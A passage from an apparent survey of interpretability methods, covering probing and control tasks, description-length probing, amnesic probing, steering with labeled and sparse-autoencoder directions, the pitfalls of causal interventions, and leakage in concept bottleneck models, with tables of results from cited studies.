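Hewitt and Liang write that only the probe can learn a control task, because the labels are random. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this on GPT-2 in *Probing via Prompting*. If control accuracy depended only on the probe, replacing GPT-2's parameters with random numbers should not change that accuracy. They compared a linear probe, a multilayer probe and their own method, which trains a short prefix for the input so that GPT-2 itself outputs the tag.

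| Method | Real tags, trained GPT-2 | Control tags, trained | Real tags, untrained GPT-2 | Control tags, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 89.6% | 48.8% | 38.8% | 35.8% |
| Multilayer probe | 94.0% | 69.6% | 47.9% | 45.7% |
| Trained prefix | 94.3% | 74.5% | 13.1% | 7.7% |

Control accuracy fell sharply for all three methods. A probe must identify a word to predict its random tag, and identifying the word is apparently much easier with a trained GPT-2. Selectivity therefore depends on both the probe and the activations.

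The two tests give opposite results for the prefix method. On the trained model, it has the lowest selectivity of the three methods, about 20 points, which suggests that it learns the most on its own. But on the untrained model, it barely beats the 12.6% scored by always guessing the most common tag, so it seems to learn the least. Li and colleagues rely on the untrained-model test to conclude that their method is the most selective, and they take its success on the trained GPT-2 as evidence that GPT-2 encodes the tags.

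For a concept dictionary, though, high control accuracy is a problem whatever its cause, because the same method, applied to the same activations, would also have found categories that nobody believes in. Comparing the results with those from an untrained network separately tests whether training made the concept readable or whether it was already readable from the input and the network's design.

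A linear probe's accuracy on a randomized network depends on how much of the network is randomized. When Li and colleagues randomized all of GPT-2, the probe's accuracy on the real tags fell by more than 50 points. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors and randomized only the layers above them. A linear probe on this network scored 96.3%, almost the same as the 96.6% it scored on ELMo's trained second layer. Selectivity differed more, at 20.6 for the untrained layers and 31.4 for the trained one, which suggests that the probe relied more on word identity when the layers were untrained.

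### Whether "encoded" and "learned by the probe" are different things

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the question that control tasks try to answer. They define probing as measuring how much information the activations carry about a label. A probe's average prediction error, measured as cross-entropy, is then

$$\text{error}=H(T)-I(T;R)+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q)$$

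Here $T$ is the tag and $R$ the activation. $H(T)$ is how uncertain the tag is without the activation, and $I(T;R)$ is how much of that uncertainty the activation removes. The last term is the gap between the probe's predictions $q$ and the best possible predictions $p$, and it is never negative. A better probe has a smaller gap, so it estimates $I(T;R)$ more accurately. Pimentel and colleagues therefore recommend using the most accurate probe available, however complex. In their view, if a probe learns the task, the activations encode it.

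In *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) reply with the same equation. They argue that Hewitt and Liang's distinction is valid because a low error can come from a lot of information or from a small gap. They also argue that control tasks are equivalent to the control that Pimentel and colleagues prefer, which alters the activations and leaves the labels alone. But their proof assumes that the random labels are independent of the activations. That is true when every input gets its own label, but not when each word keeps its label, because the activations identify the word. Their experiments also show little agreement between the two criteria. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation was between 0.09 and 0.16, depending on the language.

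Pimentel and colleagues are right that a probe cannot extract information that the activations lack, at least when researchers test it on enough new data. But they also show that this establishes little, because a model like BERT almost certainly produces different activations for any two different sentences, so its activations carry all the information in the sentence. A strong enough probe can recover anything that someone could work out from the text, including whether the number of letters in it is prime. Every such concept is "in" the activations in this sense, so finding one there doesn't show how the model sorts its inputs.

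They therefore measured how much information BERT adds beyond the identity of the word. For parts of speech, they found a gain in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations between words, the gain appeared in every language but was never more than 12%. This supports the worry behind control tasks, since the word alone provides most of the information a probe needs to predict the tag.

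The remaining question is how easily a probe can extract a concept. Pimentel and colleagues say the field needs a formal definition of ease of extraction. *Pareto Probing* (2020) suggests scoring probes on accuracy and simplicity and keeping those that no other probe beats on both.

### Description length

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) measure in bits how easily a probe can extract labels from a model's activations. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the activations for a set of texts, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If the labels follow a simple pattern in the activations, Bob can soon predict most of them, and Alice needs few bits to confirm or correct his predictions.

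In the version that is easier to run, Alice sends the labels in blocks. The first block goes without any help from a probe. Alice and Bob then each train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to shorten the next block. The total length is

$$L=m\log_2 K+\sum_{j=2}^{S}\;\sum_{n\in B_j}\log_2\frac{1}{q_j(c_n\mid h_n)}$$

where $K$ is the number of possible labels, $m$ is the number of labels in the first block, and $S$ is the number of blocks. $B_j$ is the set of inputs in block $j$, and input $n$ has activation $h_n$ and label $c_n$. The probe trains on all the blocks before block $j$, and $q_j$ is the probability it then gives to the correct label.

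Suppose we encode eight yes-or-no labels in blocks of two, two and four. The first block takes 2 bits. If the labels mark sarcasm, the probe might give each correct label a probability of 0.8 in the second block and 0.95 in the third. Those blocks would take about 0.6 and 0.3 bits, for a total of 2.9. With arbitrary labels, the probabilities might be only 0.5 and 0.6, and the total would be about 7 bits. Both probes might eventually reach the same accuracy, but the probe for arbitrary labels would need more examples to get there, which makes the code longer.

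Voita and Titov reran Hewitt and Liang's tagging experiment on ELMo with a large multilayer probe:

| Part of ELMo | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, control tags | Code length, real tags (thousands of bits) | Code length, control tags (thousands of bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| First layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| Second layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

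On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate with the meaningless tags than with the real ones, so its selectivity was negative. The code length was still much shorter for the real tags. Of the ten probe designs tried on the word vectors, eight were more accurate with the meaningless tags, but none gave them a shorter code length.

Another version of the method charges for the probe's parameters directly:

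$$L=\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{after}}\,\Vert\,P_{\text{before}}\big)+\sum_{n}\mathbb{E}_{w\sim P_{\text{after}}}\Big[\log_2\frac{1}{q_w(c_n\mid h_n)}\Big]$$

The first term is the length of the probe's description, where $P_{\text{before}}$ is the range of parameters that Alice and Bob expected in advance and $P_{\text{after}}$ is the range that training settles on. The second is the average length of the labels' description given a probe with parameters $w$ drawn from $P_{\text{after}}$. Training this way removes units that would lengthen the probe's description more than they shorten the labels' description. On ELMo's first layer, a probe that began with two sets of 1,000 units kept 55 and 35 when trained on the real tags, and 272 and 260 when trained on the control tags.

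Code length also separates trained networks from untrained ones more clearly than accuracy does. In a related experiment, a probe's tagging accuracy was 97.8% on ELMo's trained first layer and 95.7% with random weights above the word vectors. The code lengths were 192,000 and 294,000 bits, respectively.

The methods still give different answers about which ELMo layer is better, with selectivity higher for the second and code length shorter for the first. Tags are easier to extract from the first layer, but so are arbitrary labels for words. Code length is probably the better measure for choosing where to read a concept, while selectivity is more useful when the probe may be memorizing.

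### Surface differences between labeled sets

None of these tests detects when the labels correlate with something simpler than the concept. In the tiny model from the first section, both sarcastic sentences open with praise ("Great" and "Oh, wonderful") and neither plain sentence does, so a probe for words of praise would sort all four correctly. It would also generalize to new examples written in the same style and could easily have high selectivity.

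In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) studied this problem in probes that try to detect whether a language model saw a benchmark's questions during training. Such a probe learns to separate the suspect questions from others that the model cannot have seen. If the unseen questions are newer, they also differ in topic and style, and the probe will use those differences. Braun therefore requires that the two sets be indistinguishable to someone who reads only the text. The safest way to do this is to split one pool of questions at random before training the model. Another way is to commission a matching set. One set of math problems, for example, was written to match an older benchmark in how often people solved the problems, how many steps the solutions took and how large the answers were.

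Braun tested mismatched sets on real language models, subtracting the effect of the surface differences afterwards. The correction was larger where the two sets differed more, and it was unreliable. When Braun recomputed it with different random splits of the data, it varied 1.3 to 1.6 times as much as the test had allowed for by chance. The only significant result had a p-value of 0.0075, which rose to 0.0745 once Braun accounted for this extra variation.

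Researchers can also build the test so that surface features don't help. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* compares its probes with classifiers that use only lexical features of the text, and leaves whole types of scenario out of training. *Before the Choice* (2026) uses pairs of small worlds. In one world, one state leads to a reward and another to a dead end. In the other world, the two states swap roles, but the labels and the model's chosen action stay the same. A probe that relies on a feature that is the same in both worlds gives the same answer both times, so it must get one wrong. For sarcasm, a pair might be "Great, another Monday meeting" said by someone who hates meetings and by someone who loves them.

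### What a selective probe can still get wrong

High selectivity makes it unlikely that a probe succeeded by memorizing arbitrary labels for words, positions or whatever else the control task labeled at random. Comparisons with an untrained network and between matched examples can rule out some other explanations. But the control task only compares a category with random ones, and a category can be much easier to read than a random one even if the model doesn't use it.

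One example is the earlier category of texts that are either sarcastic and posted before noon or sincere and posted after it. Suppose every author posts all four kinds of text equally often, and the control gives each author a random yes-or-no label. The tiny model's activations contain no information about authors, so control accuracy is 50%. A linear probe reads both sarcasm and the contrived category with 100% accuracy, so both have a selectivity of 50 points. Description length may not distinguish them either, because the probe for the contrived category is also linear and would need only a few examples. Comparison with an untrained network wouldn't help if the model learned from its training data the number that makes the category readable. To tell the two categories apart, researchers have to test the probe under new conditions or find out which category the model uses.

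## Whether the model uses the concept: interventions

A model uses a concept if changing the unit that carries it changes the output in the way the concept's meaning predicts. For example, if a model uses its sarcasm unit when it talks to people, turning the unit down on "Great, another Monday meeting" should make it reply as though the speaker were pleased. Garbled text would not count as evidence that the model uses the concept. Changing a unit to test its effect is called an intervention. Researchers mainly do this in two ways: they remove the information and see what the model can no longer do, or they put in a different value and see whether the output changes to match.

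The tiny model from the first section shows how a concept can be readable but unused. Suppose it mentions an umbrella whenever its first number plus three times its second is more than 10:

| Sentence | Activation | Sarcasm score, along (3, −1) | Umbrella score, along (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Great, another Monday meeting." | (3, 1) | 8 | 6 |
| "Oh, wonderful, more rain." | (5, 3) | 12 | 14 |
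| "The meeting is on Monday." | (1, 2) | 1 | 7 |
| "Rain is likely tonight." | (1, 4) | −1 | 13 |

One step along the sarcasm direction adds 3 to the first number and subtracts 1 from the second, so the umbrella score changes by 3 − 3 = 0. Although a probe detects sarcasm perfectly, moving any distance along its direction leaves this score unchanged. One step along the weather direction, (1, 2), raises the score by 7, as its label suggests. Some other output, such as the tone of the reply, might still depend on sarcasm, so anyone who claims that the model uses a concept, or doesn't, has to specify for which behavior.

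### Properties that a task cannot need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, looked for this gap in trained networks. Their models classified pairs of sentences by whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. To make tense useless for the task, they kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, which left about 70,000 pairs for training. They trained a second set of models on the same number of ordinary pairs, then probed both sets of models for tense.

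In the simplest model, which adds up the vectors of a sentence's words, the probe scored 82.2% when tense had been useless and 82.4% when it had been useful, compared with 50% for chance. The researchers repeated the test for whether subjects and objects were singular or plural, and with three other kinds of model. The two scores differed by at most 2.7 points in all twelve comparisons. The words that revealed the property never appeared in both the probe's training and test sentences, so the probe could not succeed by memorizing them.

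Much of the information came from word vectors already trained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started the simplest model from random vectors, its score for tense fell from 83.7% to 60.1%. That was still above chance, and it was again about the same whether or not tense could help with the task. In an artificial task, a network was trained to detect whether two strings began with the same letter, and the letter "c" appeared at random in half of the strings. A probe could detect the "c" well above chance, although less well in smaller networks, which suggests that networks with spare capacity keep information their task doesn't require.

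### Removing a property

These experiments show that probe accuracy can be the same whether or not a task needs a property, but they don't show whether a particular model uses that property. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Amnesic Probing* by removing properties from BERT's final activations and measuring how well it could still predict words.

They train a linear classifier to predict the property and delete the directions it relies on from every activation. They then train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat until no linear classifier beats always guessing the most common label by more than one percentage point. Deleting any directions may do damage, so they also delete the same number of random directions for comparison. Before any deletion, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly.

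| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy afterward | Word accuracy after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
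| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Part of speech passes this test clearly. Removing it does far more damage than removing random directions, and when Elazar and colleagues gave the 45 tags back to the model and retrained its last step, accuracy recovered to 92.7%. A probe finds the start of a phrase 85% of the time, against 59% for guessing, but phrase boundaries fail the test because removing that information does not hurt BERT's performance. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and damage was only about 0.09, though six is too few to conclude much about the general relationship.

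Elazar and colleagues also conclude that grammatical relations matter, but this is less convincing. Their method removed 738 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional activations. Removing that many at random cut accuracy to 12.3%, and giving the grammatical labels back restored it only to 73.8%, so most of the damage may not come from losing grammatical information.

The result for phrase boundaries also depends on the task. For the results in the table, the input included the word BERT was predicting. When that word was hidden, as in most of BERT's training, accuracy was 57.7%. Removing phrase starts lowered it by 0.8 points and removing phrase ends by 1.5, while removing random directions lowered it by less than half a point. The method removes only information that a linear classifier can find, and only from the last layer. BERT may have used phrase boundaries only in earlier layers.

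### A labeled dictionary that can edit GPT-2

Removing information from a model shows whether the model needs it. Replacing one value with another is a stricter test, because the researcher has to predict the new output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) ran a test of this kind in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, and it provides the strongest evidence for labeled dictionaries. They gave GPT-2 Small the name task from earlier, with sentences like "Anna and Tom were at the shop, and Tom handed the bag to".

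They labeled each sentence with three attributes: the repeated name (Tom), the other name (Anna) and the order in which the names first appear. The direction for "the other name is Anna" is the average activation over all sentences where that is true, minus the average over all sentences. Each activation $a$ should then be close to

$$\hat a=\bar a+u_{\text{other}=\text{Anna}}+u_{\text{repeated}=\text{Tom}}+u_{\text{order}}$$

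where $\bar a$ is the overall average and each $u$ is a direction from the dictionary. To change Anna to Maria, a researcher subtracts one direction and adds another:

$$a_{\text{edited}}=a-u_{\text{other}=\text{Anna}}+u_{\text{other}=\text{Maria}}$$

Makelov and colleagues first replaced activations throughout the relevant parts of GPT-2 with versions rebuilt from three directions each, and the model still did the task well. Then they edited single attributes. As a standard, they copied in the real activations from a sentence with the new value and noted which word the model predicted. Their edits gave the same word more than 80% of the time in every part of the model they tested. (For the repeated name this means little, since the model often gave that word without any edit.)

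Sparse autoencoders did worse. Those trained on sentences from this task could change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the other name, but they needed more units. Those trained on general web text often needed 32 or more units, and editing that many replaced nearly everything the autoencoder had reconstructed. These controlled the model about as well as task-trained autoencoders restricted to random directions. Makelov and colleagues did not tune their autoencoders exhaustively, so better ones might close some of the gap.

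One failure seems less likely to go away with tuning. In one component, both names affected the output about equally, but the directions for the repeated name were slightly shorter. Across a wide range of settings, the autoencoders found units for many of the other names but few for the repeated ones. When Makelov and colleagues shrank the signal for the other names, more units for the repeated ones appeared. An unlabeled dictionary can therefore miss a concept that the model uses and that a labeled dictionary finds because its builders looked for it.

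However, the labels had a big advantage because the three attributes came from an earlier study that had already worked out how GPT-2 Small does this task. Makelov and colleagues found the choice of attributes crucial. They also warn that judging dictionaries against a labeled one could undervalue a good dictionary that doesn't fit a "human-chosen ontology". Their result shows that human labels can describe a model accurately when researchers choose them after studying how it works. It provides less evidence about lists that people write in advance.

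The method offers some protection against a bad list. If the activations carry no linear information about an attribute, its directions shrink toward zero as the data grows. But an attribute that is readable from the activations would still get directions of normal length, and only the edits would show whether the model uses it.

### Steering with labeled and unlabeled directions

Makelov and colleagues studied one narrow task, while *AxBench* covers many more concepts and tests steering as well as detection. Researchers steer a model by adding a concept's direction to its activations while it answers an ordinary request, then check whether the concept appears in the answer. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the request and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so it is zero if any rating is zero.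 For each concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths and scored the best one on separate requests.

| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which fine-tunes the model on labeled examples | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a labeled direction trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
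| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder, unit chosen by its published description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, unit chosen with labeled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Difference-in-means and the linear probe, which both learn directions from labels, detected concepts equally well, but difference-in-means steered the model more than twice as well. The sparse autoencoder steered better than the probe but worse than difference-in-means. Using labeled examples to choose the autoencoder's units greatly improved detection but did not improve steering. As with BERT's phrase boundaries, a direction that is good for reading a concept is not necessarily good for changing what the model does.

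Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the autoencoder scored low partly because of its labels, which language models had written. Wu and colleagues had suspected the same. Jørgensen and Hansen instead named units with the tags that people put on their own posts in Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball". They matched a unit to a tag if the unit was active on posts with that tag and mostly inactive on others. Units named this way, with tags from several of the forums, steered the larger Gemma model about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, but not as well as a prompt.

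The two tests are not directly comparable because Jørgensen and Hansen kept the 50 best matches between units and tags, while Wu and colleagues had to steer toward whatever concepts were on their list. The tags were also simpler, and prompting scored higher with them. Still, the units strongly affected the output even when Jørgensen and Hansen chose them only for matching the tags, without checking their effect first. This suggests that human labels can help pick out directions that affect the output, even when the labels weren't used to find those directions.

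Steering shows that a direction can produce a concept, but not that the model normally relies on it. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model.

### Edits that take a model outside its normal range

Suppose the tiny model has one more rule: if its first number is above 6, it adds the excess to the umbrella score. The highest first number in the table is 5, so the rule has no effect on those sentences. A researcher pushes "The meeting is on Monday" three steps along the sarcasm direction, from (1, 2) to (10, −1). The original part of the umbrella score is still 7, but the new rule adds 4, and the total of 11 makes the model mention an umbrella. The edit has triggered a rule that the unedited sentences never trigger, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the model uses sarcasm to decide when to mention umbrellas.

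Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily edits push activations outside their normal range. Suppose all of a model's activations for some class lie within a distance of 1 from (0, 0), and two of them are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Combining the first number of one with the second number of the other gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the center. With enough swaps, this problem arises for nearly every shape except a box aligned with the axes. In real networks, the researchers found that three common methods, including rebuilding activations with a sparse autoencoder, moved activations away from their natural distribution. They also cite published experiments that multiplied a unit's value by as much as 15.

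Leaving the range is harmless if later layers ignore the unusual part of the activation, because that part then doesn't affect the output. Grant and colleagues call a departure "pernicious" when it switches on a pathway that is normally inactive, as in the umbrella example, and they note that what counts as harmful depends on what the researcher is claiming. They reduced the problem by adding a penalty for unnatural activations when training the edit. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) objects that this penalty shrinks all departures without targeting the pernicious ones. It also builds test cases with known answers, which researchers can use to score methods for detecting pernicious departures.

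A simpler check compares an edit with another that is just as unnatural. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) did this for a model that states how confident it is in its answers. Edits at one position in the text changed the stated confidence. Edits at the next position moved the activations about as far from normal but had a much smaller effect. General disruption therefore can't explain the result, though a dormant pathway that starts at the first position still could.

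### Maps flexible enough to fit any algorithm

The other limit on interventions comes from the proof by Sutter and colleagues that an unrestricted translation, or map, can match any network to any algorithm. The proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
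- The network has enough layers and units to lay out the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network already gives the right answers when nobody intervenes.

The argument depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. Because each input produces a different activation, a complicated enough map can identify the input and compute the algorithm's answer after the intervention. Because every answer has an activation that produces it, the map can supply the activation for that answer. The map then contains the algorithm, and the network only has to pass on the result.

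Sutter and colleagues' experiments went beyond the proof by matching algorithms to networks that could not do the task. Besides the untrained language models mentioned earlier, they matched the algorithm to two small Pythia models that fail to learn the name task even after full training. A larger Pythia model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but with a flexible map the match was nearly perfect at every stage, including before training. With a linear map, the match improved roughly in step with the model's performance.

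Testing on new cases helps. The flexible map failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training, because it had learned something about particular names rather than a general rule that the network followed. Restricting researchers to linear maps also has some support. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing such a variable in a non-linear form, although small networks trained on artificial tasks do store variables this way.

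### Linear maps can mislead too

Linearity does not give complete protection, as the tiny model shows. The direction (4, 2) is the sum of the sarcasm direction, (3, −1), and the direction of the umbrella score, (1, 3). The sarcastic sentences score 14 and 26 along this direction and the plain ones score 8 and 12, so it still separates them. Suppose a researcher raises the score of "The meeting is on Monday" to that of its sarcastic counterpart, 14, by moving its activation along (1, 3). The activation moves to (1.6, 3.8), and the umbrella score rises from 7 to 13. Sarcasm again seems to cause talk of umbrellas, but this time the edited activation is close to (1, 4), which the model produces for "Rain is likely tonight", so a check for unnatural activations would probably miss the problem.

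Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove in *Parasite Features* (2026) that an invertible linear map can do this whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another controls the output, even if the model never connects the two. They trained such a map on a small Pythia model to make the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the next verb was singular or plural. English has no such rule, but after the edit, the model could continue "The man next to the counter" with "are".

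Nobody would believe that result, but their second example is a plausible one. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy, and researchers had suggested that it keeps a marker for whether to carry a one. If so, switching the marker off in 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Sutter, Yao and colleagues found a two-dimensional part of the activations where such edits worked. When they deleted it, accuracy fell only to 98.8%, while deleting random parts of the same size left it at 99.1% on average. The model hardly needed the supposed marker. (Models can sometimes compensate for a deleted part, so this is strong evidence and not proof.)

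An edit is better evidence that the model uses a concept when removing the same information also makes the model perform worse. How researchers found the direction also matters. Makelov and colleagues computed their directions as plain averages and did not train them to change the output, so the directions are less likely to accidentally link a readable signal to an unrelated one that controls the output. Wu and colleagues trained ReFT-r1 partly to change the output, so its higher steering score is weaker evidence about what Gemma does without intervention.

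## Leakage: labeled units that carry more than their label

A model can use a readable unit that also carries information its label does not account for. Researchers call this extra information leakage, and two coin tosses are enough to show it. Let the concept C be the result of one fair coin and the task label Y the result of another, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The input reveals both results, and the model has to predict Y. Its only labeled unit, named after C, takes these values:

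| C | Y | Unit's value | Unit's value after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the unit always gives the correct value of C. But its exact value also reveals Y, because 0.9 and 0.3 occur only when Y is 1, and 0.7 and 0.1 only when Y is 0. The unit therefore carries a full bit of information about Y, although C itself carries none because the coins are independent. A researcher who checks the unit against its labels finds no errors, and one who sees the model predict Y perfectly from this unit might conclude that C determines Y.

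Rounding the unit's value before the model uses it removes the leak. The values 0.9 and 0.7 both become 1, the other two become 0, and the model can predict Y no better than chance.

### Why joint training rewards leakage

Joint training fits the concept half and the task half of a bottleneck model together, by minimizing the task loss plus λ times the concept loss. Suppose we measure both losses in bits, so that a prediction costs $\log_2(1/p)$ when it gives the correct answer a probability of $p$. A clean unit for C outputs exactly 1 or 0. Its concept loss is 0, but the task half can only guess Y, which costs 1 bit. The leaky unit gives the correct value of C a probability of 0.9 half the time and 0.7 the other half, so its concept loss is

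$$\tfrac12\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.9}+\tfrac12\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.7}\approx 0.33$$

If the task half learns which values go with which Y, the leaky unit's task loss falls to 0. The total loss is then 1 for the clean unit and 0.33λ for the leaky one, so training favors the leaky unit whenever λ is below 3.

A larger λ does not rule leakage out. A unit with the values 0.99, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.01 carries the same bit about Y at a concept loss of only 0.03, and it has a lower total loss than the clean unit until λ reaches about 34. Smaller gaps add even less to the concept loss, although they are harder to find and use in training. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) follows Koh and colleagues in setting λ to 0.01 for the bird photographs. At that weight, a unit that carried no information about C and tracked only Y would add 0.01 to the total loss.

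How much of the leakage affects the answer also depends on the task half. In the coin example, the values for the two results of Y alternate, so a task half with a single cut-off would be right only 75% of the time. A more flexible network could reach 100%.

Leaked information can be spread across several units. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives the example of a model that sorts cats from dogs using the concepts "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs both have fur and tails, so these concepts should not help distinguish them. But the concept half could learn to score fur slightly above tail for cats and slightly below it for dogs. Both scores would stay high, and the task half could identify the animal by comparing them. If a user then sets the fur score to 1 to confirm that a cat has fur, the signal is lost and the model can become less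 accurate, even though the user's input is correct.

### Leakage without joint training

Leakage can occur even without joint training, when the concept half is trained first and then frozen. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) found this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They took images of handwritten digits, removed every 4 and 5, and kept equal numbers of odd and even digits. They trained one unit for "is 4" and one for "is 5", and only then trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using the two units' probabilities. The correct label for both units was "no" for every image, so the labels could not help the second network. Its accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%.

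This happens because a unit's probability depends on how far an image lies from the unit's boundary between yes and no. Images that are clearly not 4s still lie at different distances from that boundary, and those distances preserve part of the layout of the data. The direction along which the images vary most alone predicts whether a digit is odd or even with 86% accuracy. The correlation with that direction was −0.72 for the "is 4" unit and −0.67 for the "is 5" unit.

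Design choices unrelated to the concepts can also change how useful a unit appears. On an artificial dataset with three concepts, Mahinpei and colleagues predicted the task with 74.5% accuracy from the true concept labels. They reached 95.9% from the raw outputs of the part of the model that predicts concepts, although those outputs identified the right concept only 87.0% of the time. When they squeezed the same kind of outputs into the range from 0 to 1, task accuracy fell to 89.5%. The data and the concepts had not changed, so neither 95.9% nor 89.5% measures how closely the concepts relate to the task.

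A third experiment used joint training and left a concept out. The inputs depended on three independent numbers, x, y and z, and the task was to say whether at least two were positive. The model had labeled units for "x is positive" and "y is positive" but none for z. The true labels for x and y allow at most 75% accuracy, because they settle the answer only when the two signs agree. When the signs differ, the answer depends on z, which is effectively a coin toss. The model was right more than 90% of the time whenever λ was 0.1 or less. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the two units scored 0.97 and 0.98 at identifying their own concepts, but each also scored about 0.75 at predicting the sign of z.

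Mahinpei and colleagues tested two repairs, and neither stopped the leakage. One was to give the model a third, unlabeled unit that it could have used for z. The labeled units still predicted z at 0.68 and 0.69, and the unlabeled unit did not reliably learn z. Even in a model with labels for all three concepts, each unit predicted the other concepts at 0.63 to 0.67. The other repair was a method that removes the correlations between units, but they could still predict every concept from every unit. Uncorrelated quantities can still carry information about each other. For example, a number drawn with equal probability from −1, 0 and 1 is uncorrelated with its own square.

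### One concept that does the work of ten

Margeloiu and colleagues looked for leakage in the models that grade knee arthritis from X-rays. They trained each kind of bottleneck model with only one of the ten clinical concepts at a time, which should leave it with little to go on. For comparison, they predicted the grade from the radiologists' true value for the same concept. The table gives the typical size of the error in the grade, averaged over five training runs:

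| Source of the concept values | Best single concept | Worst single concept | Average over single concepts | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Sequential training | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Independent training | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| True values | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.16 |

With joint training, any one concept predicted the grade nearly as well as all ten. Each unit must have been passing on information about the grade that its concept's true value does not contain. Sequential training gave slightly lower errors than the true values did, which fits the small leak that Mahinpei and colleagues found with that method.

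Independent training came closest to the true values. Its units carry the same extra information as in sequential training, but its task half was fitted to the true labels and so could not learn to use that information. Margeloiu and colleagues suggest that independent training may be the only one of the three methods that works as intended.

Margeloiu and colleagues also used saliency maps, which estimate how much each part of an image affects a unit. In the bird models, the unit for wing pattern depended on the whole bird, even with independent training. Wing pattern can apparently be predicted from the rest of the bird, which is easy when every bird of a species has the same label. This is weaker evidence than the X-ray results, because they suspect that existing saliency methods may not suit these models.

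### Hard concepts

The leaks so far occur with soft concepts, where the task half receives each unit's probability. With hard concepts, it receives only 0s and 1s. Havasi and colleagues train the task half of their hard model on the true labels. For a new input, the model draws a 0 or 1 for each concept according to its predicted probability, predicts the answer, and averages over many draws. In the coin example, a unit at 0.9 would produce more 1s than a unit at 0.7. But the task half has learned from the true labels that C doesn't predict Y, so it gives Y a probability of 50% whether it receives a 0 or a 1, and nothing leaks.

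Hard models usually predict less accurately than soft ones. Havasi and colleagues give two reasons. First, the list may lack concepts the task needs, which a soft model can make up for by leaking. Second, the concept half predicts each concept separately. Suppose a blurry photograph shows an animal that has either fur or scales, and the model gives each a probability of 0.5. Half of the time, separate draws then produce an animal with both or neither, and no such animal appeared in the task half's training data. Havasi and colleagues instead predict the concepts one after another, using the concepts already drawn, so that drawing "fur" lowers the probability of "scales".

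*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) reports that hard concepts also leak, although less. Mistakes are one way this can happen. Unless a hard unit is always right about its concept, it could be wrong more often for one answer than for another, and its value would then carry extra information about the answer.

Mahinpei and colleagues point to a different problem, which arises with long lists. They used images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7 and made up meaningless concepts. For each concept, they gave every pixel a random weight between 0 and 1, added up the weighted pixels, and labeled an image "yes" if the sum was below a random cut-off. They then predicted whether the digit was even, either from these labels or from the probabilities produced by a network trained to predict the labels.

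| Number of random concepts | Accuracy from hard labels | Accuracy from soft predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A similar network that used the pixels directly reached 99%. So 100 soft scores for meaningless concepts kept most of the information the task needed, and the hard labels kept much of it. Because all the weights were positive, each concept was roughly a test of how much ink an image contained. Zeros and sixes tend to contain more ink than ones and sevens, which probably explains part of the hard labels' accuracy.

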